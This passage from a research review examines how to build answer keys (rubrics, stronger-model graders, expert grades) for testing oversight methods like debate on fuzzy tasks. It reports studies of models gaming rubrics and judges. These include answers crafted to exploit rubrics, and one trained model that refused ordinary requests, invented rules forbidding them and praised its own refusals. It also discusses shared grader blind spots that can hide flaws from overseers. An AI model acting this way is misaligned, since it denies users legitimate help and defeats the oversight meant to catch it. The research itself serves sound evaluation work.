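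Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0 per cent with four sampled rubrics per request and 46.8 per cent with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubric.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to fool a judge. Human preferences also decided which answer was right, which gave human-written criteria a natural advantage. The models had to write their rubrics from the request alone. In the training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics based on a reference answer did slightly better than human-written ones. The rubric writer's knowledge may therefore matter more than whether the writer is a person, but for a research plan, an expert would still have to supply that knowledge.

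The usual remedy is to have experts write the rubrics, but this introduces other faults. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts check rubrics from five public collections, two human-written and three synthetic, for eight kinds of fault.

| Share of rubrics with the fault, per cent | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, subjective terms | 53 | 87 |
| Several requirements bundled together | 26 | 60 |
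| Facts to check, with nothing to check them against | 42 | 47 |
| Wrong aim, or needless strictness | 63 | 20 |
| A missing requirement | 47 | 37 |
| The same requirement counted twice | 26 | 23 |
| Similar scores for answers of different quality | 21 | 40 |
| Top score easy to get without better work | 0 | 13 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics, and the two groups covered different tasks. The last row is weak evidence that experts write rubrics nobody can exploit. With those sample sizes, it represents four exploitable rubrics, all synthetic. If four of the 49 rubrics were picked at random, all four would be synthetic about 13 per cent of the time.

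The difference in strictness is too large to be due to chance. This is a problem for an oversight test, because a judge that approves a good but unconventional plan would lose marks for disagreeing with the key.

### How consistent the marking is

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade one another's answers. The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

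agreement = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance).

Agreement between the judges equals 1 when every judge gives each answer the same mark. The six judges reached 0.922 when given whatever official answers and marking criteria the examiners had published. Replacing them with much more expensive models brought no improvement.

For 12 of the questions, Lin took parts of this material away:

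| What the judges received | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Criteria, and the official answer where one existed | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria alone made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised marks by 7.4 per cent of full marks, and the judges distinguished less between good and bad answers. They still told good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions that a judge can check only against the official answer, the spread in marks fell by about two-thirds.

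Lin concludes that nearly all the benefit comes from the official answer, but no condition in the experiment kept the criteria and removed the official answers. Most fuzzy tasks, including research plans, have no official answer, so the conclusion may not apply to them. The nearest evidence comes from three of the 12 questions, all essays, for which the examiners had published criteria but no official answer. The six models' average marks on these differed by no more than 4 per cent of full marks, whether or not the judges had the criteria. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and there were no human markers to settle which.

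Criteria can help even without an official answer. The judges in *RubricBench* had none and still gained 22 to 28 points when human criteria replaced their own. The two results are consistent if a rubric helps only to the extent that it contains something the judge didn't know. The criterion "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", from the medical rubric described earlier, is part of an official answer. A criterion such as "well argued" adds little, however many levels it has. Rubrics for research plans should therefore specify what a good plan contains, but more specific rubrics are more likely to be too strict.

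The agreement figure can also mislead on fuzzy tasks. On six questions with no published criteria, it was only 0.466, although the judges' marks for each answer were about as close together as on most other questions. Agreement was low because the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark. If the judges' marks for an answer typically differ by 0.05 of full marks, and the answers' average marks have a standard deviation of 0.22, agreement is 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.05²), or about 0.95. If the standard deviation is 0.043, as on these six questions, agreement falls to about 0.43 with no change in how the judges mark. A report on rubric grading should therefore give the spread of marks across answers as well as the agreement.

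### Marking long work

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on work by AI agents that was longer than examination answers. The work included research reports of about 7,100 tokens and records of coding sessions of about 49,400 tokens. In each of 2,458 cases, a judge had to decide whether the work met one yes-or-no criterion.

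| Balanced accuracy, per cent | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3 | 70.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |

This is the best evidence for breaking a rubric into yes-or-no criteria, since the strongest models grade such criteria about as well as people. The last two models, which served as weak judges in the debate experiments on code, would grade long coding sessions poorly.

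However, the criteria were unusually clean, because Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6 per cent of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that depended on a subjective preference. Half of the human-written rubrics in *RIFT* contained vague or subjective terms, so a typical rubric for research plans would probably be harder to apply.

Small error rates on individual criteria also compound across a rubric. If a grader marks each criterion correctly 89.4 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it marks all ten criteria of a rubric correctly only 33 per cent of the time (0.894¹⁰). This often does little harm to a weighted sum, because one wrong mark moves the score slightly and errors in opposite directions cancel. But if an answer must meet six compulsory criteria to pass, the same grader would fail about half of the answers that meet all six.

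Experimenters can reduce these errors by querying the grader more times. Asking about four or five criteria at once lowered every tested model's accuracy on the coding sessions, often by ten points or more, so it is safer to ask about one at a time. Taking the majority of three to five repeated verdicts also helped, though it can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

Writing a new rubric changes scores more than marking again with the same one does. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), an agent read a software project and wrote weighted yes-or-no criteria for a requested change. A judge then marked patches (proposed code changes) without running them. When the judge marked the same patches repeatedly against one rubric, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.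 When the agent wrote the rubric again, the standard deviation was about 0.08. If an experiment used a new rubric for each condition, researchers could mistake this variation for an effect of the critic.

### Whether scores match results

Because software has tests, Gerek and colleagues at the company Faros AI could compare their rubric scores with test results. They scored 7,291 patches that 15 systems had submitted for 500 real software issues. When one patch for an issue passed the tests and another failed, the passing patch got the higher rubric score 82.6 per cent of the time on average, counting ties as half. Among issues that had both kinds of patch, the scores separated them perfectly on 27 per cent and did no better than chance on 9 per cent.

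Some disagreements came from flawed tests. In one issue, a program crashed when a user entered an out-of-range year. Nine systems wrote patches that handled the crash the same way as the program's other input errors. All nine patches earned a full rubric score but failed because the test required the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentioned. In another case, the tests accepted a patch that broke the way the program grouped sorted data. The rubric checked for this, and the patch scored 0.083.

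In other cases the rubric score was wrong. One patch scored 0.943 although a malformed line stopped the program from loading. For another issue, four patches made effectively the same one-line change, but the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. The patches that the projects' developers had accepted averaged only 0.81, and 9 per cent of them scored below 0.5.

The scores also separated passing patches from failing ones less well when the passing patch differed from the developers' solution. The rate was 87.2 per cent for passing patches that resembled that solution and 76.3 per cent for the others. This gap is consistent with overly strict criteria, even though the agent writing the rubric had not seen the solution and was told to allow other approaches.

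In biology, the agreement looks much weaker. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw data on which genes are active where in a tissue and asked for a specific scientific conclusion. In one of the 24 tasks, an agent has to find which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. A program checks the final answer, and four judge models score the analysis against a rubric of key decisions, such as whether the agent used the tumour's family tree or only compared gene activity.

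Of the 792 runs that the judges scored, 94 per cent earned some rubric credit, but only 5.9 per cent reached the right answer. Among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, 34 per cent reached the right answer. The judges' scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, but the correlation between rubric score and success was only 0.24.

The scores predict success better than these figures make it seem. A run that scored in the top tenth was nearly six times as likely to succeed as an average run, and the top tenth contained more than half of all the successes. A successful run outscored an unsuccessful one 79 per cent of the time, not far below the 82.6 per cent for software. The correlation is low partly because success was so rare. If half the runs had succeeded, the same degree of separation would give a correlation of about 0.5, assuming bell-shaped scores.

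Many of the high-scoring failures were also mostly sound work with a wrong conclusion, and they deserved partial credit. The program may also reject valid conclusions that nobody anticipated. But partial credit can't be the answer key for a test of whether a judge can tell if a conclusion is right, because a judge that correctly rejected a careful analysis with a false conclusion would appear to have made a mistake.

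The differences between systems are more worrying. With the same software around them, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 8 of 72 runs and GPT-5.4 in 4, but GPT-5.4 averaged about 63 per cent on the rubrics and Gemini 46.5. The four judges were all OpenAI or Anthropic models, and those companies' models received the highest rubric scores. Close agreement between the judges doesn't rule out a shared preference for a particular working style. Diks and colleagues use the rubrics only to find where a run went wrong, and take the benchmark score from the program.

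### Rubrics against lawyers' preferences

There is no program to check the answers to legal tasks. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares rubric scores with pairwise preferences on 30 such tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate in qualities such as analytical depth, precision and nuance. Practising lawyers either scored the three answers against an expert-written rubric or said which of each pair they preferred.

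The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. Preferences averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150. Giving a preference also took less time, with a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

The intended order came from the instructions given to one model, so it is not an independent measure of quality. Those instructions varied general qualities like nuance, which experts find hard to turn into criteria, so the design probably favoured comparisons. An answer written to be "intermediate" might still contain every point in the rubric. But the lawyers' preferences followed the intended order closely, so they did see differences that mattered to them, and the rubric scores mostly did not reflect those differences. Experts wrote the rubrics, and the criteria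 were small and separate, as defenders of rubrics usually recommend.

Expert preferences may therefore be a better answer key for testing whether a weak judge can tell which plan is better overall. But they don't explain why one plan is better, and the proposed test also needs reasons. *JudgmentBench* suggests using rubrics to inform comparisons, not to replace them. Researchers could also use comparisons to set a rubric's weights. If experts regularly prefer plans that meet one criterion over plans that meet another, the first criterion should count for more.

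### Earning the score without the quality

Nobody in the experiments described so far was trying to exploit the rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model try to do so on questions whose evidence does not support the conclusion the question demands. An honest answer has to admit this. One task asks for a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence supplied gives no such probability and includes no trials on preventing infection.

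A model under test wrote a rubric for each question. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it alongside an honest answer. The rubric counted as exploited if the designed answer scored at least as high as the honest one and broke a list of rules about what the evidence allowed. On the ivermectin question, the rubric gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed that the drug never works. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

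Across 150 questions, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. On the 45 questions that most of an initial group of models had failed, it ranged from 36 to 98 per cent. Telling the models to reward faithful handling of the evidence reduced the share on those 45 questions from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36 to 22 per cent for Opus 5, though the drop for Opus 5 may be due to chance.

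None of 45 attempts exploited a rubric written from the rules about the evidence. A sound rubric was therefore possible for these questions, but this result was almost guaranteed because the same rules defined what counted as exploitation. Whoever wrote the rubric also had to know already that the question had no answer, and there may be no one who knows that about a new research problem.

The rates depend heavily on which model checks for broken rules. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the checking model. The share of exploited rubrics was 33 per cent with Claude Opus 5, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models also flagged all 15 cases that Opus flagged, so the problem is real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about two.

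### Revising the rubric during training

If a model finds a gap in a rubric, someone can add a criterion to close it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automated this during training. At each step, another model compared answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version of it, and turned the differences into new criteria. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, wanted to catch habits that appear only during training, such as including praise for an answer's relevance in the answer itself to get a better grade.

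They justify the method with a bound. Suppose an answer's true quality U is a weighted sum of criteria, and the reward R includes only the criteria in the rubric. Let g_U and g_R be the directions in which training on each would push the model, and let π(answer) be the probability that the model gives an answer. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π(answer)‖²] · (sum of the missing criteria's weights).

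The less weight the rubric leaves out, the less training can be misdirected. The bound assumes that the grader makes no mistakes and that every criterion in the rubric belongs there. Adding a bad criterion would introduce an error that the bound does not include.

The team trained a small Qwen model on general requests and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the Qwen model's answers with another model's. One column of results adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

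| Training | Win rate, per cent | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed rubrics, model-written | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Fixed rubrics, human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written, new criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Human-written, new criteria from comparison with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Human-written rubrics did better than model-written ones here, as on seven of the study's nine measures. But the adjusted column suggests training on fixed rubrics mostly taught the model to write longer answers, as in the early runs by Goel and colleagues. The added criteria produced a real but much smaller gain of two to four points.

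Rezaei and colleagues did not count how often the model exploited its rubrics, so the study shows that revising the rubrics improves results, but not that it prevents exploitation. The method also misses any trick that both versions of the model use, because it relies on comparing them.

### What a test needs and what a reward needs

A test of an oversight method can tolerate quite a lot of random error in its key. Suppose half of the plans are good and the key mislabels a share e of them, regardless of what the judge read. The judge's measured rates are then

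- true positive rate: (1 − e) · TPR + e · FPR
- false positive rate: e · TPR + (1 − e) · FPR

where TPR and FPR are its real ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured J = (1 − 2e) · J.

If e is 0.15, roughly the error rate of the better judges with human rubrics in *RubricBench*, a J of 0.40 without a critic and 0.60 with one would be measured as 0.28 and 0.42. The measured J is still higher with the critic, but the experimenters would need about twice as many plans to be equally sure of the difference.

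Errors that favour one condition are far more dangerous. For example, the rubric might omit the flaws that good critics tend to find. Experts could check for such errors by grading a sample of plans from every condition without knowing which condition each came from. This is feasible for a test, since Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work for their 2,458 labels, or about 12 minutes each. The experimenters should also freeze the rubric before comparing conditions, because rewriting it can change scores a lot.

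Training puts different demands on a rubric than testing does. With GRPO, one question's rubric can be harsher than another's, or change during training, without doing harm, as long as every answer in a group is graded by the same criteria. But a rubric that someone could exploit on 8 per cent of questions might work well in a test where nobody tries to exploit it, while a model trained on it might learn to give dishonest answers to those questions. Training on a judge's preferences carries the same risk, as Kenton and colleagues found in mathematics.

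A debate-training experiment on research plans would use the judge's verdict as the reward and the hidden rubric only to measure the result, so training would not directly reward exploiting the rubric. But a rubric that experts had checked on ordinary plans might still fail on plans that thousands of training steps had made more convincing, so the experts would have to grade a fresh sample late in the training run.

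## Whether a stronger model can stand in for the answer key

Rubrics take expert time to write and can still miss what matters. The answer key for a fuzzy task can instead come from a model that is better at the task than the models being tested. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such a model as the reference grader in future work on debate, with smaller models writing and judging the answers during training.

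The design goes back at least to 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against an imperfect reward model and tracked their progress with a separate "gold" score, which rose and then fell. Cost is the main reason not to use the better grader routinely in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to reward every answer, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, only once every 20 training steps.

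### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton (2026) give the fullest example in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They study tasks that experts can grade well, but only for a small number of answers, and they use Claude Opus models in place of the experts. In one setting, Qwen3-8B writes short stories of about 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.1 grades them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for alignment research and plans the best first experiment, which should take one researcher about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 grades the plans.

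The expert writes a detailed critique and then gives a score from 0 to 100. For the research plans, 50 stands for what a median alignment researcher might write. The everyday reward comes from a small grader, which starts as a copy of the model in training. For the stories, the version with rubrics works like this:

1. The model writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
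2. A strong model compares ten of the expert's gradings with the small grader's and writes a rubric to bring the two closer. The researchers generate 20 such rubrics and keep the three whose scores best match the expert's on 800 other gradings.
3. The model trains for 50 steps on the small grader's scores.
4. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the average has not fallen clearly, training continues. If it has, the researchers stop and return to the first step with the latest stories.

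They stop at that point because over-optimisation proved hard to reverse. In the fine-tuning version, they instead train the small grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and update it with new ones every few hundred steps.

Ye and Benton report the performance gap recovered, which is 0 per cent for the untrained model and 100 per cent for a model trained directly on the expert's scores. Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The savings in the table are relative to the number of expert grades that direct training used.

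| Everyday reward | Stories, gap recovered | Research plans, gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Small grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Small grader with rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned small grader | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics stopped helping after the first update. Ye and Benton think that once a model has trained against the small grader, new instructions no longer correct the grader's judgement enough. Writing a separate rubric for each task, as in most of the tests described earlier, helped little on stories and not at all on plans.

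For the research plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. If the baseline is instead a model trained against the small grader without rubrics, as in Kenton and colleagues' calculation, rubrics recovered 29 per cent for stories [(35 − 8) / (100 − 8)] and −7 per cent for plans [(35 − 39) / (100 − 39)]. The negative figure corresponds to less than one point of the expert's score, so it probably means no difference.

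Fine-tuning worked much better, but only when the grader learned from the expert's comments. A grader trained on the scores alone became exploitable within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. This is useful for real experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to give it a precise score.

Fresh comments also mattered. When the researchers restarted training from the original model, graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not recover all of it.

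Even with this reduction, experts would have a lot of grading to do. The rubric run on stories used about 3,000 expert grades, which implies about 150,000 for direct training. If a human expert needed ten minutes per story, 3,000 grades would take 500 hours. Recovering 80 per cent of the gap would take about 1,250 hours, and recovering all of it would take more than 8,000.

The expert's scores are also noisy. When Opus 4.1 grades the same story repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. This hardly affects an average over 150 test stories, but it matters for individual scores. If one story deserves five points more than another, and each score has a standard deviation of 4.5, grading each story once would put them in the wrong order about 22 per cent of the time. Grading each four times and averaging the scores would cut that to about 6 per cent. Differences between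 training runs are harder to average out, because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### Blind spots that the graders share

If a model recovers the whole gap in this experiment, Claude Opus scores it as highly as a model trained directly on Opus's scores, but its stories may still be bad. Opus graded stories under instructions to penalize clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so its scores partly measure a particular taste.

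A more serious objection is that the test is circular. If the small grader and the expert both miss the same flaw, training can make that flaw more common in the answers while both scores rise, and nothing in the experiment would reveal it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used those judges to train models on general requests. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the training reward climbed to its maximum while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With judges that reasoned first, both scores rose. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of the models trained with these reasoning judges, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented rules that forbade them, and praised its own refusals.

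Rewriting the reference grader's instructions to target this trick did not help. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a public creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90 per cent of the time.

The successful judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, models still exploited them, but gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting answers low scores. A judge that closely imitates the reference grader may therefore inherit its weaknesses. Ye and Benton's best graders also learned from the expert's critiques, so some of the 80 to 100 per cent they recovered could come from sharing the expert's weaknesses. Having people read a hundred of the final stories would be an easy way to check.

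How often two models share a blind spot depends on which models they are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors. It averaged 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Between frontier models and small open ones it averaged only 0.07. If two judges err at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

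P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The small judges were wrong about 34 per cent of the time and the frontier models about 11 per cent, so both would be wrong on about 4.8 per cent of the pairs. The small judge would therefore repeat about 43 per cent of the frontier model's errors, only somewhat more than the 34 per cent expected by chance. By the same formula, two of the three frontier models with the 0.56 correlation, each wrong 8 per cent of the time, would share about 60 per cent of their errors. This suggests that a much stronger model could serve as the reference grader in an experiment with a small judge, but that one frontier model would be a less reliable check on another.

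Those figures come from a test with fairly clear answers. On a set of safety judgements, the three frontier models agreed with the recorded preference only 71 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their disagreements with it was 0.60. At those rates, two of the models would both disagree with the record on about a fifth of the pairs, although some of those disagreements may reflect debatable labels.

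*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given too. Haiku and Opus, the pair in the research-plan experiment, both come from Anthropic. Choosing another company's model only partly helps. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better reference graders may therefore be less independent of each other.

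A panel of reference graders reduces random errors but not shared ones. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For the three frontier models, that is 3 / 2.12, or 1.4. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar analysis in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Even a different kind of automatic grader may not be independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a specialised decision model's confident errors, though some of these "errors" could come from disagreement among the human raters.

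### How far the imitation of a gap goes

One reply to the circularity objection is that the experiment is meant to imitate a gap in ability and doesn't need to find the truth. Ye and Benton describe their work as a scaled-down analogy. The small grader stands in for the everyday supervisor, and the stronger model stands in for someone who knows more. As in sandwiching, the reference grader only has to be better than the supervisor.

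A stronger model can stand in for the answer key when the question is how well a weak grader can learn to follow a better one. Ye and Benton can find out how many expert grades a method needs, or how often the small grader needs updating, without knowing whether Opus judges short stories well.

Using a stronger model as the reference grader is harder to justify for debate, which is supposed to lead the judge towards the truth and not towards the grader's opinion. Suppose the reference grader is wrong about 10 of 100 research plans, and a judge working alone is right about 70 per cent of the plans the grader gets right and 70 per cent of those it gets wrong. The judge agrees with the grader on 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 plans. Now add a critic that shares all ten of the grader's mistakes, persuades the judge of each, and changes nothing else. Agreement rises from 66 to 73 plans, so the researchers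 would report that debate had helped, even though the number of plans the judge gets right falls from 70 to 63.

The example is extreme, but a critic from the same model family as the reference grader would push the result in that direction. Developers should therefore choose a critic and a reference grader whose errors overlap as little as possible.

The imitation also leaves out failures that might appear only with a much larger gap between overseer and model. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge and the model in training in their mathematics experiment had similar architectures and training data, whereas people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. They add that earlier models may well judge later ones in practice, which would make the experiment more realistic.

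A fall in the reference grader's score is better evidence than a rise. When Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, the score Sonnet gave it peaked at 31.2 per cent and then declined, while the score GPT-4o mini gave it kept rising to 72. They argue that a constant bias in either grader could not make the scores move in opposite directions, because it would shift that grader's whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

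That reasoning fails if the reference grader's bias applies to a feature that becomes more common during training. Suppose the grader unfairly takes ten points off answers with bullet points, and training raises the share of such answers from 20 to 90 per cent. The average score would fall by seven points even if quality stayed the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors that change with the model could produce such a decline, so they also examined the answers. They found repetitive, template-like writing, which supports their conclusion that the model was exploiting the training judge.

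When both scores rise, the evidence is much weaker, as Liu's experiment showed. Grading the same answers another way can expose some of these cases. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference panel, which they call a stronger reference and not ground truth. When the training judge was fairly reliable, the panel's rubric scores rose along with the training reward. But strong judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, which were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A stronger model's judgment can therefore depend on whether it has a rubric.

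Researchers can also plant a known bias in the training judge, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They then know one of the judge's errors and can check whether the model learns to exploit it, without needing a full answer key. This avoids part of the circularity, but it gives them no information about biases they did not plant.

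### Graders who have done the work

A person can also be better informed than the judge without being smarter. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes having engineers grade a model's attempt at a task they have just finished themselves.

Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what the change should achieve. After the engineer finishes, a model turns those notes into a full specification and writes conditions for an automatic judge, which the engineer can check. An AI agent then attempts the task from the saved copy. The engineer decides whether the agent's work could replace their own, or leaves that to the judge.

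According to the post, a grade should take less than 5 per cent of the time spent creating the task. The post also suggests keeping the total grading time close to the time it takes to do the task once, which allows about 20 grades. For a ten-hour task, that is 20 grades of half an hour each. These figures are estimates from people who have been trying the method, not results.

The proposal responds to a bias in existing tests. According to the post, HCAST, a set of software tasks for AI agents, contains too few fuzzy tasks, because tasks that are hard to grade rarely get into benchmarks. Models tend to do best when they can check their own progress, so the tests may overestimate their ability to do long projects. Two publications from the research group Epoch AI support the general point. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that the tasks in three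 tests of paid digital work were well defined and relatively self-contained, and *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares relying on benchmarks to searching under a streetlight. Tests of oversight probably have the same bias, since they too need tasks that somebody can grade.

If the answers stay fixed, researchers running an oversight test can reuse 20 grades per task, comparing them with the judge's verdicts after debate, after consultancy and with no arguments. Training would use up the grades much faster.

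The engineer's knowledge comes from doing the task, so it is less likely to contain the models' blind spots. But engineers may favour solutions that resemble their own, and the specification and grading conditions still come partly from a model. One reader, who maintains software systems, also pointed out that a good change must not break months later, but an engineer who has just finished the work can't yet know whether it will.

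Grading with an automatic judge that has the engineer's solution would be cheaper, but the judge might not use the solution properly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that language models often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with the answer they would give without it. That finding concerns factual questions and may not apply to software.

Experts who did not do the task can also grade a sample, but each answer costs more to grade. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with manual review on 18 software issues that had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. A sample this small can reveal a large difference between two ways of grading, but not a modest difference between two oversight methods.

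| Source of the answer key | Cost | Independence from the models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Low enough to follow a whole training run | Weak, especially within one company's models | Any task, including those it grades badly |
| Expert rubric, marked by a model | High once per task, then low | Experts choose the criteria, but a model applies them | Flaws that the experts foresaw |
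| Experts grading a sample | High for every answer | Strong | Any task with qualified experts, but few answers |
| Engineer who has just done the task | Perhaps 5 per cent of the task's cost per grade | Strong, apart from the model-written specification | Recent work, mostly software |

Exploratory research and strategy documents remain difficult for all of these. The post acknowledges that its method will not work for the fuzziest tasks, and suggests testing them as parts of larger projects with a clearer goal.

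A test of debate on research plans could combine a stronger model's grades for every plan with expert grades for a sample. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted sample for finding the errors that judges share. With 200 expert grades, researchers could estimate a 10 per cent error rate in the reference grader to within about 4 percentage points. They should draw the sample from all the plans, not only those on which the models disagree, because the judge, the critic and the reference grader will agree on any plan affected by a blind spot they share.
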